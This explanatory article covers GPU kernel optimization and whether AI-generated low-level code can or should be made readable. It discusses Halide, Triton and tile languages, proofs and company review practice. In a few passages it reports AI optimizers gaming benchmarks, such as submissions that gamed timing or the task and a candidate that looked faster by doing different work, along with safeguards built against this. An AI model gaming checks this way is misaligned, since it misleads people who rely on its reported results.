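# Performance and readability in AI-generated low-level code

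## How fast low-level code is made and why it is hard to read

Low-level code is written close to the hardware. It includes functions that run on a graphics processor (GPU), assembly routines, and the intermediate code that a compiler produces before machine instructions. Programmers put up with its difficulty because it is fast, and in machine learning even a small speedup to the right operation is valuable. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports that a few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication and attention, account for nearly all of a large language model's computing.

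AI systems now write much of this code, and the fastest versions they produce are often impossible for a person to follow. This raises the questions of whether anyone can require such code to be readable and, where nobody can, what could replace reading it. The answers depend on what makes the code hard to read, and understanding that takes some knowledge of the machine.

### The machine

A GPU runs tens of thousands of threads at once. Each thread is a single sequence of instructions with its own working values. A kernel is a function that all of these threads run, each on its own part of the data. The programmer writes it as instructions for one thread, and only a set of index numbers distinguishes that thread from its neighbours. A single kernel launch often involves millions of threads, according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*.

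Threads come in blocks of up to 1,024. The hardware assigns each block to one of the chip's multiprocessors and splits it into warps, groups of 32 threads that advance together. The H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, has 132 multiprocessors.

A GPU has several levels of memory, which differ greatly in speed. Each thread keeps its working values in private registers. The threads of a block also have a common scratchpad called shared memory, which lasts only as long as the block does. Global memory is much larger and every thread can reach it. It's the "80 GB" in an H100's specifications. NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher* also lists two levels of cache, which the hardware fills automatically. Simon Boehm's worklog *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022) cites measurements on a 2017 chip of about 750 GiB per second for global memory and about 12,000 for shared memory.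 Because global memory is so much slower, most GPU optimization is an effort to fetch each number from it as few times as possible.

A barrier is a point in the code where each thread in a block waits until all the others have arrived. Without one, a thread may read a value that another thread hasn't written yet. Tensor cores are hardware units that multiply two small matrices in a single instruction.

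### From PyTorch to machine code

In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, a single call to `torch.matmul` multiplies two matrices. Trifonov (2026), in *Modern GPU Matmul Optimization*, traced that call on a recent NVIDIA card and found that it goes directly to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, which runs a kernel that specialists have already tuned. A programmer who wants a different kernel can write it in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in Triton, a Python-based language in which the programmer works with tiles (small blocks of a matrix) and the compiler handles the individual threads.

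Both routes lead to PTX, NVIDIA's virtual instruction set, which another compiler turns into machine code for a specific chip. PTX is the lowest level that NVIDIA documents publicly, as Vu and Tan note, so it's also the lowest level a person can read with a manual. It is still hard to read. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows a PyTorch matrix multiplication next to an AI-written PTX kernel for the same job, and the PTX is about 300 lines long.

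### One matrix multiplication, step by step

Multiplying a matrix A by a matrix B means filling each cell of a result C with the sum of products along one row of A and one column of B:

```
for i in rows of C:
    for j in columns of C:
        for p in 0 .. K-1:
            C[i][j] += A[i][p] * B[p][j]
```

Anyone who knows the definition can check this by eye. The simplest GPU version gives each thread one cell, so thread indices replace the two outer loops and only the inner loop remains. Boehm measured this version on an NVIDIA A6000 at 1.3% of the speed of cuBLAS. Memory traffic makes it slow. For matrices of about 4,000 by 4,000, the threads together request up to 548 GB of data without caching, although the matrices require only 268 MB of transfers.

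Boehm's first improvement changed two lines that determine which thread handles which cell. The threads of a warp then read neighbouring addresses, so the hardware can merge their requests. This raised speed from 1.3% to 8.5% of cuBLAS. The compiled instructions stayed the same because the merging happens inside the chip while the kernel runs, so even a careful reader of the assembly would not see the sixfold speedup.

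The next optimization, **tiling**, has each thread compute a small tile of C. A thread computing one cell loads two numbers for each multiplication, while a thread computing an 8-by-8 tile loads 8 numbers from A and 8 from B and uses them for 64 multiplications. When Trifonov switched off only this optimization in a finished kernel, the running time rose from 275 to 1,404 microseconds.

The index arithmetic becomes harder to read. The row that used to be `i` is now a sum such as `32*b + 2*t + r`, where `b` numbers the block, `t` the thread within the block and `r` the row within the thread's own tile. The column splits the same way. The arithmetic is simple, but every memory access in the kernel now contains such a sum, and a program with a 2 where a 4 belongs looks just as plausible. These sums are the first appearance of what compiler writers call a schedule, the choices of order, tiling,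 memory placement and parallelism that affect speed but should not change what the program computes. The schedule was barely visible in the three loops, but it takes up most of the code from here on.

**Staging in shared memory.** Neighbouring threads need overlapping parts of A and B, so it pays to fetch a slab of each matrix once, put it in shared memory and let the whole block work from there:

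```
for each slab along K:
    copy this thread's share of the slab to shared memory
    barrier
    update this thread's part of C from shared memory
    barrier
```

The first barrier makes sure that the slab is complete before any thread uses it. The second, which is easier to forget, stops a fast thread from loading the next slab over numbers that a slower thread is still reading. Such data races are among the nastier bugs in GPU code. Boehm added staging before tiling, and staging alone raised performance only from 8.5% to 12.8%, partly because the automatic cache had already caught much of the reuse. Adding tiles per thread brought the kernel to 68.7%.

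Staging also brings in a hidden layout. Shared memory consists of 32 banks, each of which can serve one 4-byte word per cycle. If several threads of a warp access different words in the same bank, the bank serves them one at a time. *Worklog*, a set of notes on optimizing this same operation for the H100, describes a case where each row holds 128 numbers, so all the numbers in a column fall in the same bank. Declaring the rows 132 numbers wide and leaving four unused removed the conflicts on writing, but not the worse ones on reading, where the indices follow another pattern. A reader who sees the 132 can't explain it from the mathematics of matrix multiplication.

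With a **vectorized load**, a thread can fetch four adjacent numbers in one wide transaction. In CUDA, the programmer tells the compiler to treat the address of one number as the address of a bundle of four, which is correct only if the address is suitably aligned. This step took Boehm's kernel from 68.7% to 78.4% of cuBLAS performance. Trifonov, using a 2026 compiler, measured no gain because the compiler now merges regular loads automatically, though it still fails to do so on less regular kernels. Some of the ugliness in existing GPU code therefore probably no longer makes the code faster, but one can't tell which parts without timing them.

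Using tensor cores makes code much faster but also much harder to read. Pranjal Shankhdhar's worklog *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100* starts from Boehm's algorithm adapted to 16-bit numbers, which ran at 32 TFLOPs (trillion floating-point operations per second), compared with 716 for cuBLAS. Replacing the inner multiplication with tensor-core instructions and using a new hardware unit to copy tiles raised the speed to 317 TFLOPs.

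An instruction now replaces the innermost loop in the source. It multiplies, for example, a 64-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-16 one. The CUDA C++ guide had no entry for it, so Shankhdhar had to write it in PTX. Its 1,024 results are spread over the registers of 128 threads, eight to each, in a pattern that programmers have to look up. The inputs must be in shared memory, in a scrambled order that avoids bank conflicts. Shankhdhar calls this layout "too complex to be loaded by hand" and reports that NVIDIA's diagrams of it are wrong. The copying unit produces the right order automatically, so even the person who wrote the kernel relies on a layout that they have not worked out.

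Tensor cores get their speed from low-precision inputs, typically 16 bits or fewer, so the fast kernel's results also differ slightly from those of 32-bit loops. Whether the two count as equivalent depends on how large a difference one accepts.

**Overlapped copying.** After reaching 423 TFLOPs with larger tiles, Shankhdhar timed the main loop and found that each load took 1,415 clock cycles and each round of tensor-core work took 703, so the tensor cores were idle more than half the time. The fix is to split the block's threads into producers, which only copy slabs into a circular buffer, and consumers, which only multiply. One set of barriers signals that a slot in the buffer is full, and another signals that it is free again. This raised the speed to 498 TFLOPs.

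By now the order of the lines has little to do with the order in which operations run. Two loops run side by side, and to tell whether a given read is safe, a reader has to work out which barrier guards which slot in which round. *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a guide to programming the chip generation after the H100 with Google's JAX library, gives a harder example. At one stage, two blocks cooperate on each copy, but the hardware reports completion only to the lead block. The second block therefore never waits for its data, which is correct but looks like a bug to someone checking the code for missing waits.

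Shankhdhar's later refinements are smaller, and some are odd. Giving the consumers more registers and the producers fewer raised the speed from 610 to 631 TFLOPs, and Shankhdhar guesses at the reason but asks readers for a better explanation. Using 128 of the chip's 132 multiprocessors was slightly faster than using all of them, because the tiles then divide evenly into groups that reuse the cache. A barrier available only through PTX helped bring the kernel to 704 TFLOPs, and the final version runs 7% faster than cuBLAS on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Some of these choices came more from experiment than from reasoning, so a reader can't work out from the code alone why they are there.

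Speed and clarity do not trade off at a fixed rate. On Blackwell, the generation that the JAX guide covers, a four-line kernel in *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Dakkak, Liu and Wang, 2025) reaches 0.3% of cuBLAS's performance. The JAX guide's basic kernel, about 50 lines without its setup code, reaches 59.4%. The library provides the pipeline and the tensor-core multiplication as ready-made operations, so the schedule is still there but the reader sees less of it. Getting from 59.4% to 109.6% requires separate roles, paired blocks and extra barriers. Whether it is reasonable to demand readable code depends largely on how much of this a better language could hide.

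### Why the same operator gets written again and again

A schedule fits one set of circumstances, and these keep changing, so specialists have to repeat this work for the same operation. If they had to do it only once per operation, the difficulty would be tolerable, because a few people would master each kernel and everyone else would call it.

Most obviously, the speed of low-level code depends on the chip it runs on. Boehm's finished kernel ran at 93.7% of cuBLAS's speed on the A6000, but the same algorithm reached only about 4% on the H100. That comparison is too harsh because, as Shankhdhar points out, cuBLAS was using tensor cores on the H100 and Boehm's algorithm was not. Still, a program has to be organized differently to use the units that make the H100 fast. Vu and Tan describe how programmers similarly rewrote attention code for each chip generation as new copying and multiplication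 instructions arrived.

Low-level code also depends on the number format and the shape of the data. Models now run in BF16 (16 bits), FP8 (8 bits) and NVFP4 (4 bits), and each format needs its own instructions and its own handling of scale factors. A tile size that suits a large square matrix can work very badly for a long thin one, and a kernel can leave out many checks if its dimensions are guaranteed to divide evenly. Vu and Tan mention two popular systems for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, which each ship their own version of a normalization step called RMSNorm. One version accepts any size, while the other is built for the sizes its developers expect.

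New model designs multiply this work. For *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark built at NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,400 separate computations that might deserve an optimized kernel from 124 AI models. They conclude that manual optimization can't keep up indefinitely and that AI-based optimization is becoming necessary. NVIDIA has an interest in seeing its chips well used, but the conclusion is hard to dispute when there are thousands of computations, several formats and a new chip generation every couple of years, and few people can do the work.

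AI systems are suited to optimizing low-level code because the task comes with a slow version that already works, and a computer can compare outputs and measure times without human help. In an early demonstration, *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025) had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro propose optimization ideas in plain English, turn each idea into several CUDA kernels, and carry the fastest into the next round. For one convolution (an image-processing operation), the first attempt took 7.02 milliseconds, compared with 1.41 for PyTorch. Moving the work to tensor cores in 16-bit arithmetic halved that time. Overlapping memory copies with computation made the kernel slightly slower. Two rounds of storing precomputed indices in shared memory then brought the time down to 1.37 milliseconds, slightly faster than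 PyTorch.

These are mostly the same techniques as in the matrix multiplication above, found by trial. The result had limits: the researchers wrote one of the ideas themselves, each kernel was tuned to a single problem size, and the test accepted errors of up to 0.01, which allowed the switch to 16 bits. Those models are long out of date. By March 2026 Lin and colleagues could run an AI optimizer over all 235 problems in their benchmark, though some of its submissions gamed the timing or the task and were not really faster.

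Kernel production no longer depends on how many experts there are, but the number of people who can read kernels has not grown to match. Zhang and colleagues write that a human reviewer can reason about all possible inputs, which no set of tests can do, but that agents now generate kernels faster than experts can verify them.

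## What readability is for and whether it can be required

People read code for several purposes, and a kernel can be readable enough for one purpose but useless for another. The questionnaire in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) defines readability as how easy code is to understand, but doesn't specify what the reader wants to understand. A narrower definition suits low-level code better. Code is readable for a given purpose if a competent programmer with the manuals at hand can achieve that purpose by studying the code within the time somebody is willing to pay for.

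### What people read code for

The most basic purpose of readability is to let people find out what function the code computes. The fastest code is mostly too hard to read for this, and few people would recognise matrix multiplication in the finished H100 kernel. That is tolerable if someone has also written the function as a slow, plain program. Even tidy source doesn't always show exactly what the code computes. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes how the Triton compiler used to merge a multiplication followed by an addition into a single instruction. The merged instruction skips a rounding step, so the exact result depended on whether the compiler had merged the two operations, which the source didn't show. OpenAI has since removed this merging from the compiler and written the merged instruction explicitly into its own kernels.

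People also read code to find faults. A reader may notice a missing barrier that tests might expose only once in a million runs. Fast kernels make this much harder, because wrong index calculations look plausible and correct synchronization can look wrong. Code that is easy to read isn't necessarily more trustworthy, either. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) examined decompiled programs, which are source code that a tool has reconstructed from machine code. The reconstructions were easiest to read when the original compiler had applied no optimization, but only 8.6% of those behaved fully or partly like the original program, compared with 16.0% at the highest optimization level, where they were hardest to read. Decompiled programs are very different from GPU kernels, but the result is still a reason not to treat clarity as a sign of correctness.

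A third purpose of readability is to let people change the code later, for a new chip or a new data format. The fastest code is very hard for people to change, though this may matter less if agents can regenerate it. Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, had hand-written "megakernels", which combine many of a model's operations in one launch. It reports in *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* that agent-written kernels were 28% faster on an NVIDIA B200, at 2,118 tokens per second against 1,649. If an agent can write a better kernel from scratch, nobody has to modify the old one, although an engineer in the middle of an outage may still need to.

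Programmers also learn techniques by reading each other's code. They learn little from a finished kernel, since even its author may not know why a setting works. A record of failed and successful attempts is often more instructive, and an AI system can keep one automatically. AI models need good examples too. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes compiler-generated kernels as poor training material because they often lack clear structure, meaningful names and comments.

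Finally, a reader may notice behaviour that nobody specified, such as a kernel that keeps results from an earlier call or works only for the sizes in the test. Reading is hardest to replace for this purpose, because a test covers only what its author thought of. The reader doesn't always need to understand the whole schedule, since a branch that checks for one particular input size can be obvious in an otherwise impenetrable kernel. If the check is hidden in the index arithmetic, though, a reader will probably miss it.

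### The argument against a readability rule

A programmer who cares about speed could object to any readability rule as follows:

1. The fastest code must exploit details of the hardware.
2. Code that exploits those details is unreadable.
3. A rule requiring readable code therefore excludes the fastest code.
4. So the rule costs speed.

The premise about hardware is the best supported. *PEAK* (2025), which presents an AI assistant for kernel optimization, points out that compilers have to be general-purpose, while maximum speed takes specialized optimizations. Programmers don't have to make those optimizations themselves if a compiler can, but compilers do this less well for new chips and unusual kernels. Apache TVM (2026), an open-source compiler project, therefore keeps its new language TIRx low-level and leaves conveniences such as automatic memory layout to other systems built on top.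 Abhyankar, Lim and Arora report the same limit in Together AI's paper on its compiler. Barber quotes their finding that agents got faster code by editing the source directly than by working in a compiler's intermediate code, which could not express certain optimizations.

The premise that such code is unreadable is weaker. Some of the unreadability has nothing to do with speed. Compilers discard names and comments, so good ones don't slow the kernel. Barriers, layouts and index sums do affect speed, but a better notation can make them easier to see. In *CAKE* (2026), agents edit a typed intermediate representation that exposes each hardware decision for inspection before the compiler generates CUDA. Its designers required it to reproduce the schedules and performance of expert-written kernels. However, a compiler does much of the inspecting, and a notation that suits it may still be hard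 for a person to read.

Even if both premises were true, a readability rule would not necessarily exclude the fastest code. Every program ends up as machine code that hardly anyone reads, and nobody wants to ban Python for that reason. A rule has to specify which layer must be readable, and it excludes only the programs that can't be produced from that layer.

There is little evidence on how much performance is lost by requiring readable code. The closest measurement comes from *TileCas* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, agents optimized 50 complete models from KernelBench, a collection of PyTorch programs for testing AI kernel writers. Some agents could write only TileLang, a relatively high-level language for tiles. Others could write only the chip maker's own low-level language, which is Ascend C for Huawei and HIP C++ for AMD. A third group could use both. The TileCas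 system also let agents use both, and added three aids: a diagnosis that connected slow low-level code to the high-level line it came from, a procedure for deciding when to switch languages, and a history of earlier versions to return to. Each run had a two-hour limit. The table gives the average speedup over the original PyTorch program for each combination of chip and AI model.

| What the agent could write | Huawei, GPT-6 Astra | AMD, GPT-6 Astra | Huawei, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | AMD, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Mean |
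|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TileLang only | 2.40 | 5.01 | 1.05 | 3.79 | 3.06 |
| Low-level language only | 3.03 | 3.15 | 1.98 | 2.92 | 2.77 |
| Both, without the aids | 2.44 | 4.70 | 1.86 | 3.94 | 3.24 |
| Both, with TileCas | 4.58 | 6.72 | 2.78 | 5.27 | 4.84 |

If TileLang counts as readable, a rule against going below it would reduce the average speedup from 4.84 to 3.06. The loss ranges from about a quarter on AMD with GPT-6 Astra to more than 60% on Huawei with DeepSeek. These figures probably overstate the effect of the rule, because the TileLang-only agents also lacked the diagnosis and the history, which might have helped them too. Letting agents use both languages without these aids raised the average only from 3.06 to 3.24. Agents restricted to low-level code did worse on average than those restricted to TileLang and took nearly twice as long to reach a first correct version.

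The argument is right that a rule can make code slower, but how much slower depends on the chip, the language and how well the agent searches. The slowdown could grow as agents get better at using low-level control, while better high-level languages would reduce it. TileLang is also only a stand-in for readable code, since Xiao and colleagues tested the programs' speed and correctness but not whether people could follow them.

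### Four forms of rule

The mildest rule requires only that the source layer be readable. People would review a program in Triton or a tile language and leave the rest to the compiler. This works well when the compiler is a fixed program that many people use and test, but less well for the system in *AI as a Compiler* (2026), where an agent translates Triton directly into PTX and skips the compiler's intermediate steps. The Triton source is still readable, but it shows only what the kernel should do, and only the tests check whether the PTX does it. The system keeps a PTX version only if it assembles, passes checks for safety and numerical correctness, and runs faster.

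Another rule would allow unreadable code, but only inside small functions with a simple interface. The interface would state what the function computes, which shapes and number formats it accepts, and which memory it may write. Programmers already treat cuBLAS this way when they call `torch.matmul`. The rule sacrifices little speed as long as the fast code fits inside a small function. It sacrifices more when the speedup comes from merging many operations, as in Together AI's compiler, because merging makes the function larger and its interface harder to state. Stating an interface also doesn't enforce it, so a kernel with a faulty index can still write outside its output.

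Requiring an explanation of every optimization would help with learning and later changes. *PEAK* criticises most AI tools for transforming GPU code in an opaque, all-or-nothing way, with little support for refining it in steps that people can interpret. But an explanation can be wrong, and some settings have no known explanation except that they ran faster. Keeping records during the search can also slow it down. Barber reports that Together AI's agents made less progress when they had human-designed tools for research and logging, and spent up to 43% of their tool calls on understanding the systems. Explaining only the finished kernel should take less work, but it makes inventing a plausible reason afterwards easier.

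The last form lets a mathematical proof replace readability. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, argue that AI-generated kernels should come with such proofs. Using a framework called Kuiper, they present verified implementations of all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level, written almost entirely by AI agents. A proof establishes what a kernel computes better than reading does, because it covers every allowed input. But it covers only the properties in the theorem, and it's of little use to someone who wants to learn the technique.

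Confining unreadable code to small functions, with a proof of correctness where possible, seems the most practical basis for a rule. It lets the agent make full use of the hardware and gives people something short to read. Explanations are useful additions, but they cannot be the main safeguard, because a false explanation of a wrong kernel may be convincing.

### Can people keep up?

The best reason to keep people reading the code is that a specification may omit something important, and someone has to notice the gap before anyone can write a check for it. All of the automatic checks above compare a kernel with something a person wrote down, so they can miss what that person forgot. Databricks, a data and AI company, ran into this with Proteus, its system for generating kernels. One candidate recorded a batch of GPU launches and replayed them as a unit, while the baseline launched each piece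 separately. The candidate looked faster because the two weren't doing the same work, which the checker's first design had not ruled out.

However, AI may produce too much code for people to read. In *250,000 Lines of Code/Week*, Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Anush Elangovan, an AMD vice president who produces that much code with 10 to 12 agents in parallel. Reading it all in a 40-hour week would mean reading about 100 lines a minute, which is far too fast for ordinary software, let alone a kernel. Xiao and colleagues cite company figures that AI generates 75% of Google's new code and wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging as of May 2026. Human involvement also does not necessarily improve performance. At the MLSys 2026 kernel contest, SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, took first place on one operation with a fully autonomous entry and second with a human-assisted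 one.

The volume argument is somewhat weaker than it looks, because a search may generate hundreds of candidates but nobody has to read the ones it discards. A company could ask engineers to read only the kernels that will run in production, especially if each runs on many machines. But specialization increases that number too. When every input shape on every chip gets its own kernel, there may still be too many production kernels for the few people able to read them. Time spent reading the reference program and the tests then covers more kernels, because one reference can serve every specialized version.

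### What companies do in practice

Databricks relies on automated validation. Li, Khudia and Jin describe in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* how Proteus compares each candidate kernel with a controlled reference and times only those that pass. It keeps some tests hidden from the agent, clears compiled code from earlier attempts, and can cross-check the time with up to three timers. It flags speedups that exceed the physical limits of the GPU, such as those above 100 times, and measures the winning kernels again before building on them. The resulting kernels for the language model Qwen 3.5 122B ran 1.8 to 5.2 times faster than the best available in vLLM.

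Li and colleagues describe no step at which a person reads the kernels, but they keep the full history of attempts and record the shape for which each kernel is safe. One winning kernel, for example, suits a batch of four with key and value dimensions of 128 and is not a general replacement. They write that drafts are easy to produce but trust is not, which makes checking the bottleneck. AMD's *GEAK v4* takes a similar approach. A separate agent applies each change in a clean workspace and measures it again, and the system never accepts the first agent's reported speedup.

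At Together AI, an engineer must approve every change generated by the compiler's agents before it reaches production, however well it did in testing, according to Cross (2026) in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*. The compiler, launched in November 2026, uses these agents to keep models running fast as traffic and chips change, according to Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference*. A single run may evaluate hundreds of candidates. Cross notes that the company has not published how it structures the review. The engineer might study the kernel line by line or look mainly at test results and timings. These give very different protection, and an engineer who approves a change is responsible for it but may not understand it.

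Google had better reasons to insist on readable code for a rule that helps Borg, its cluster manager, assign jobs to machines. The rule was discovered by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with language models. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, it targets machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, while others, such as processor time, sit unused. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average and had been in production for over a year. The company said that being human-readable made the rule easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* also describes an optional way to encourage readable code, in which a separate model call grades each program's simplicity and the search either uses the grade or discards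 programs that fail.

The scheduling rule shows that readable AI-written code can be extremely valuable, but it's an easy case. The savings come from placing jobs better, so the rule doesn't need a complicated GPU schedule to be worth using. Its readability also matters more than usual because Google evaluated candidates in a simulator built on past workloads, and an engineer can consider how a simple rule would behave under conditions the simulator never covered. For kernels, AlphaEvolve's objective was to minimize running time on Google's chips, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve*.

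## Writing the algorithm separately from its schedule

Fast kernels are hard to read largely because the same lines of code determine both what to compute and how to run it on a particular chip. Some programming languages let people write these separately. The description of the computation can then stay short, and someone who wants more speed has to change only the instructions for running it.

### Algorithm and schedule in Halide

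The best-known language of this kind is Halide, which is used for image processing. In Halide, an algorithm is a set of functions that each define a value at every point of a grid. The algorithm contains no threads or memory layout, and usually no loops. *Halide* (Ragan-Kelley, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines the schedule as the remaining choices: the order in which to compute the points, how finely to interleave one function with the next, where to store the values, and whether to store a value or recompute it each time.

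A choice belongs in the schedule only if it cannot change the output. If A is the algorithm, S the schedule and z the input, then

```
run(A, S, z)[x] = A(z)[x]
```

must hold for every schedule S that the language accepts and every output point x that the user asked for.

A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. It can work in two passes, averaging first across and then down. Here is the algorithm in Halide's style, with two alternative schedules:

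```
# algorithm
across(x, y) = (img(x-1, y) + img(x, y) + img(x+1, y)) / 3
blur(x, y)   = (across(x, y-1) + across(x, y) + across(x, y+1)) / 3

# schedule 1
across.compute_root()

# schedule 2
blur.tile(x, y, tx, ty, xi, yi, 256, 32).vectorize(xi, 8).parallel(ty)
across.compute_at(blur, tx).vectorize(x, 8)
```

Schedule 1 finishes the horizontal pass for the whole image before starting the vertical one. Schedule 2 cuts the output into tiles of 256 by 32 pixels and runs both passes on one tile before moving to the next. It also spreads the tiles over the processor's cores and handles eight pixels per instruction.

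An output pixel in row 32, the top row of the second tile down, depends on rows 31, 32 and 33 of the horizontal pass. Under schedule 1, the program has already computed those rows and loads them from memory. Under schedule 2, it computes them just for this tile, although the tile above computes its own copies of rows 31 and 32. Both schedules apply the same formula to the same inputs, so they produce the same pixel.

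Each tile needs 34 rows of the horizontal pass to produce 32 rows of output, which is about 6% extra work for that pass, but the intermediate values stay in the cache. On a four-core Intel processor, plain C++ that follows the order of schedule 1 took 6.5 milliseconds per megapixel, and Halide with schedule 2 took 0.29. Hand-optimized C++ took 0.30, but it combined the two passes in a tangle of loops and special instructions.

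The savings are larger for longer programs. Ragan-Kelley, Adams and colleagues wrote a photo filter with 99 stages as 62 lines of algorithm and 11 lines of schedule. Adobe's version, written by experts, had 262 lines and took 2.3 times as long to run. To move the filter to a GPU, Ragan-Kelley's team wrote a new 9-line schedule and did not change the algorithm.

### What the compiler guarantees

*Halide* (Ragan-Kelley, Barnes and colleagues, 2013) stated that scheduling choices cannot change an algorithm's results. The first proof came in *Formal Semantics for the Halide Language* (Reinking, Bernstein and Ragan-Kelley, 2022), which showed for the core of the language that a valid program never accesses memory out of bounds and produces the same output under every valid schedule. There are two exceptions, since the algorithm may itself contain an error, such as an undefined value, or the compiled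 program may stop with a failed check because the compiler couldn't work out suitable memory bounds. Stopping is better than giving a wrong answer, but a program that works with one version of the compiler may fail with the next.

The proof is about a mathematical model of Halide, and the real compiler didn't always match it. Reinking and colleagues found that the compiler let programmers run a loop in parallel even if the loop's condition depended on values the loop was writing, so the results could vary from run to run. Halide's developers deprecated another scheduling command, which could put the steps of a function in the wrong order and garble the output. The model leaves out the commands that assign work to a GPU.

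The guarantee limits what a schedule can do. Floating-point addition rounds at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In the formal model, programmers can't swap two summation loops or run one in parallel. Fast GPU kernels often regroup sums, so a language for writing them has to give up either exact equality or some speed.

Programmers still have to get the algorithm right and find a fast schedule, which takes skill. Ragan-Kelley and colleagues timed two professional Halide developers, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, as they scheduled three programs that were new to them. Scheduling each program took about an hour of trial and error, although the final schedules were only a few lines long.

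### Languages that work on tiles

*Triton* (Tillet, Kung and Cox, 2019) reports that Halide and similar systems were often much slower than NVIDIA's libraries on neural networks. The language it introduces, also called Triton, has no separate schedule. The programmer writes a kernel as a single sequence of operations on whole tiles, so the program still contains part of the schedule, such as the tile sizes and the order of the tiles. The compiler works out the rest, including how to divide each tile among threads, when to use shared memory and where to put barriers.

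A kernel that adds up each row of a matrix is short in Triton:

```
@triton.jit
def row_sum(x, out, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    row = tl.program_id(0)
    cols = tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    vals = tl.load(x + row * n + cols, mask=cols < n, other=0.0)
    tl.store(out + row, tl.sum(vals, axis=0))
```

Here is a CUDA kernel for the same job, written for blocks of 256 threads:

```
__global__ void row_sum(const float* x, float* out, int n) {
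    __shared__ float part[256];
    int t = threadIdx.x;
    float s = 0;
    for (int c = t; c < n; c += 256) s += x[blockIdx.x * n + c];
    part[t] = s;
    __syncthreads();
    for (int h = 128; h > 0; h /= 2) {
        if (t < h) part[t] += part[t + h];
        __syncthreads();
    }
    if (t == 0) out[blockIdx.x] = part[0];
}
```

In the CUDA version, each thread adds up every 256th number in the row and puts its subtotal in shared memory. The threads then combine the subtotals in pairs. If someone deletes either barrier (`__syncthreads`), the kernel has a data race. Triton programmers don't write the barriers, so they can't make this mistake. They can still forget the mask that stops the kernel from reading past the end of a row shorter than the tile. The order of the additions, which can affect the last digits of the sum, is visible in the CUDA version but not in the Triton one.

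*The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports that Triton kernels need hand optimization for particular workloads and that their performance varies between GPU platforms.

Programmers can now choose from many tile languages. The MLSys 2026 kernel contest accepted entries in Triton, cuTile and CuTe DSL as well as CUDA, according to Lin and colleagues. CuTe DSL is a Python-based relative of CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of C++ templates for matrix multiplication. *Triton for MTIA* (2026), a paper on running Triton on Meta's own chips, describes Helion as higher-level than Triton, and Gluon and CuTe DSL as lower-level. The table lists the languages roughly from highest-level to lowest-level.

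| Language | What it hides | What the programmer still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | What Triton hides, plus more of the tuning | PyTorch-style code |
| Triton | Threads, shared memory, barriers | Tile sizes, addresses, masks, tuning hints |
| cuTile | Threads, registers, shared memory | Tile sizes, tile operations, tuning hints |
| TileLang | Much of the thread-level code | Tile operations, with control over layouts and scheduling |
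| TLX, an extension of Triton | What Triton hides within each tile operation | Roles for groups of warps, barriers and shared memory, where needed |
| Gluon, CuTe DSL | Less than Triton | More details of the particular GPU |
| CUTLASS | The code inside its templates | Tile shapes per warp, shared-memory layouts |

### How fast tile-language kernels are

For matrix multiplication, the natural baseline is NVIDIA's own cuBLAS. In *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026) timed the multiplication of large square matrices of 16-bit numbers on three GPUs. They also wrote a CUDA kernel for comparison, using WMMA, an older interface to the tensor cores. The table gives speeds as a share of cuBLAS's speed, with ranges covering four matrix sizes.

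| GPU | Triton | cuTile | Handwritten CUDA with WMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 76–98% | not supported | 21–26% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 92–101% | 69–79% | 47–51% |
| B200 | 62–70% | 52–63% | 12–13% |

The tile languages fall furthest behind on the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip. They still easily beat the 123-line CUDA kernel there, even though the cuTile version has only 22 lines. Writing in CUDA doesn't help without the expertise that went into cuBLAS.

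Such rankings change quickly. *TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used newer versions of both compilers and found cuTile 12% faster than Triton for a large 16-bit multiplication on the B200.

The gap has been larger for attention. *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, reports speeds on the B200 up to 2.7 times those of a Triton version and 1.3 times those of cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural-network library. Its kernel is written entirely in CuTe DSL, so the advantage didn't come from using C++. In October 2026 a kernel written in TLX overtook it. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* reports 1,787 TFLOPs for sequences of 32,768 tokens, compared with 1,583 for FlashAttention-4. The gain was smaller for causal attention, where each token can draw only on earlier ones. The TLX kernel also changes how it calculates the softmax,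 a step within attention, so the language alone doesn't explain its lead. But an extended Triton can match the best expert code if the programmer writes more of the schedule.

Across a wider range of operations, most tile-language kernels run far below the hardware's limits. Cui and colleagues wrote 45 operations in both Triton and cuTile and compared their speed with the maximum that the B200's arithmetic units and memory bandwidth allow. After automatic tuning, 7 of the Triton kernels and 5 of the cuTile kernels reached 80% of that maximum. Expert code also falls short of it (FlashAttention-4 peaked at 71% of the chip's arithmetic limit), so tile-language kernels are closer to handwritten ones than to the hardware limit.

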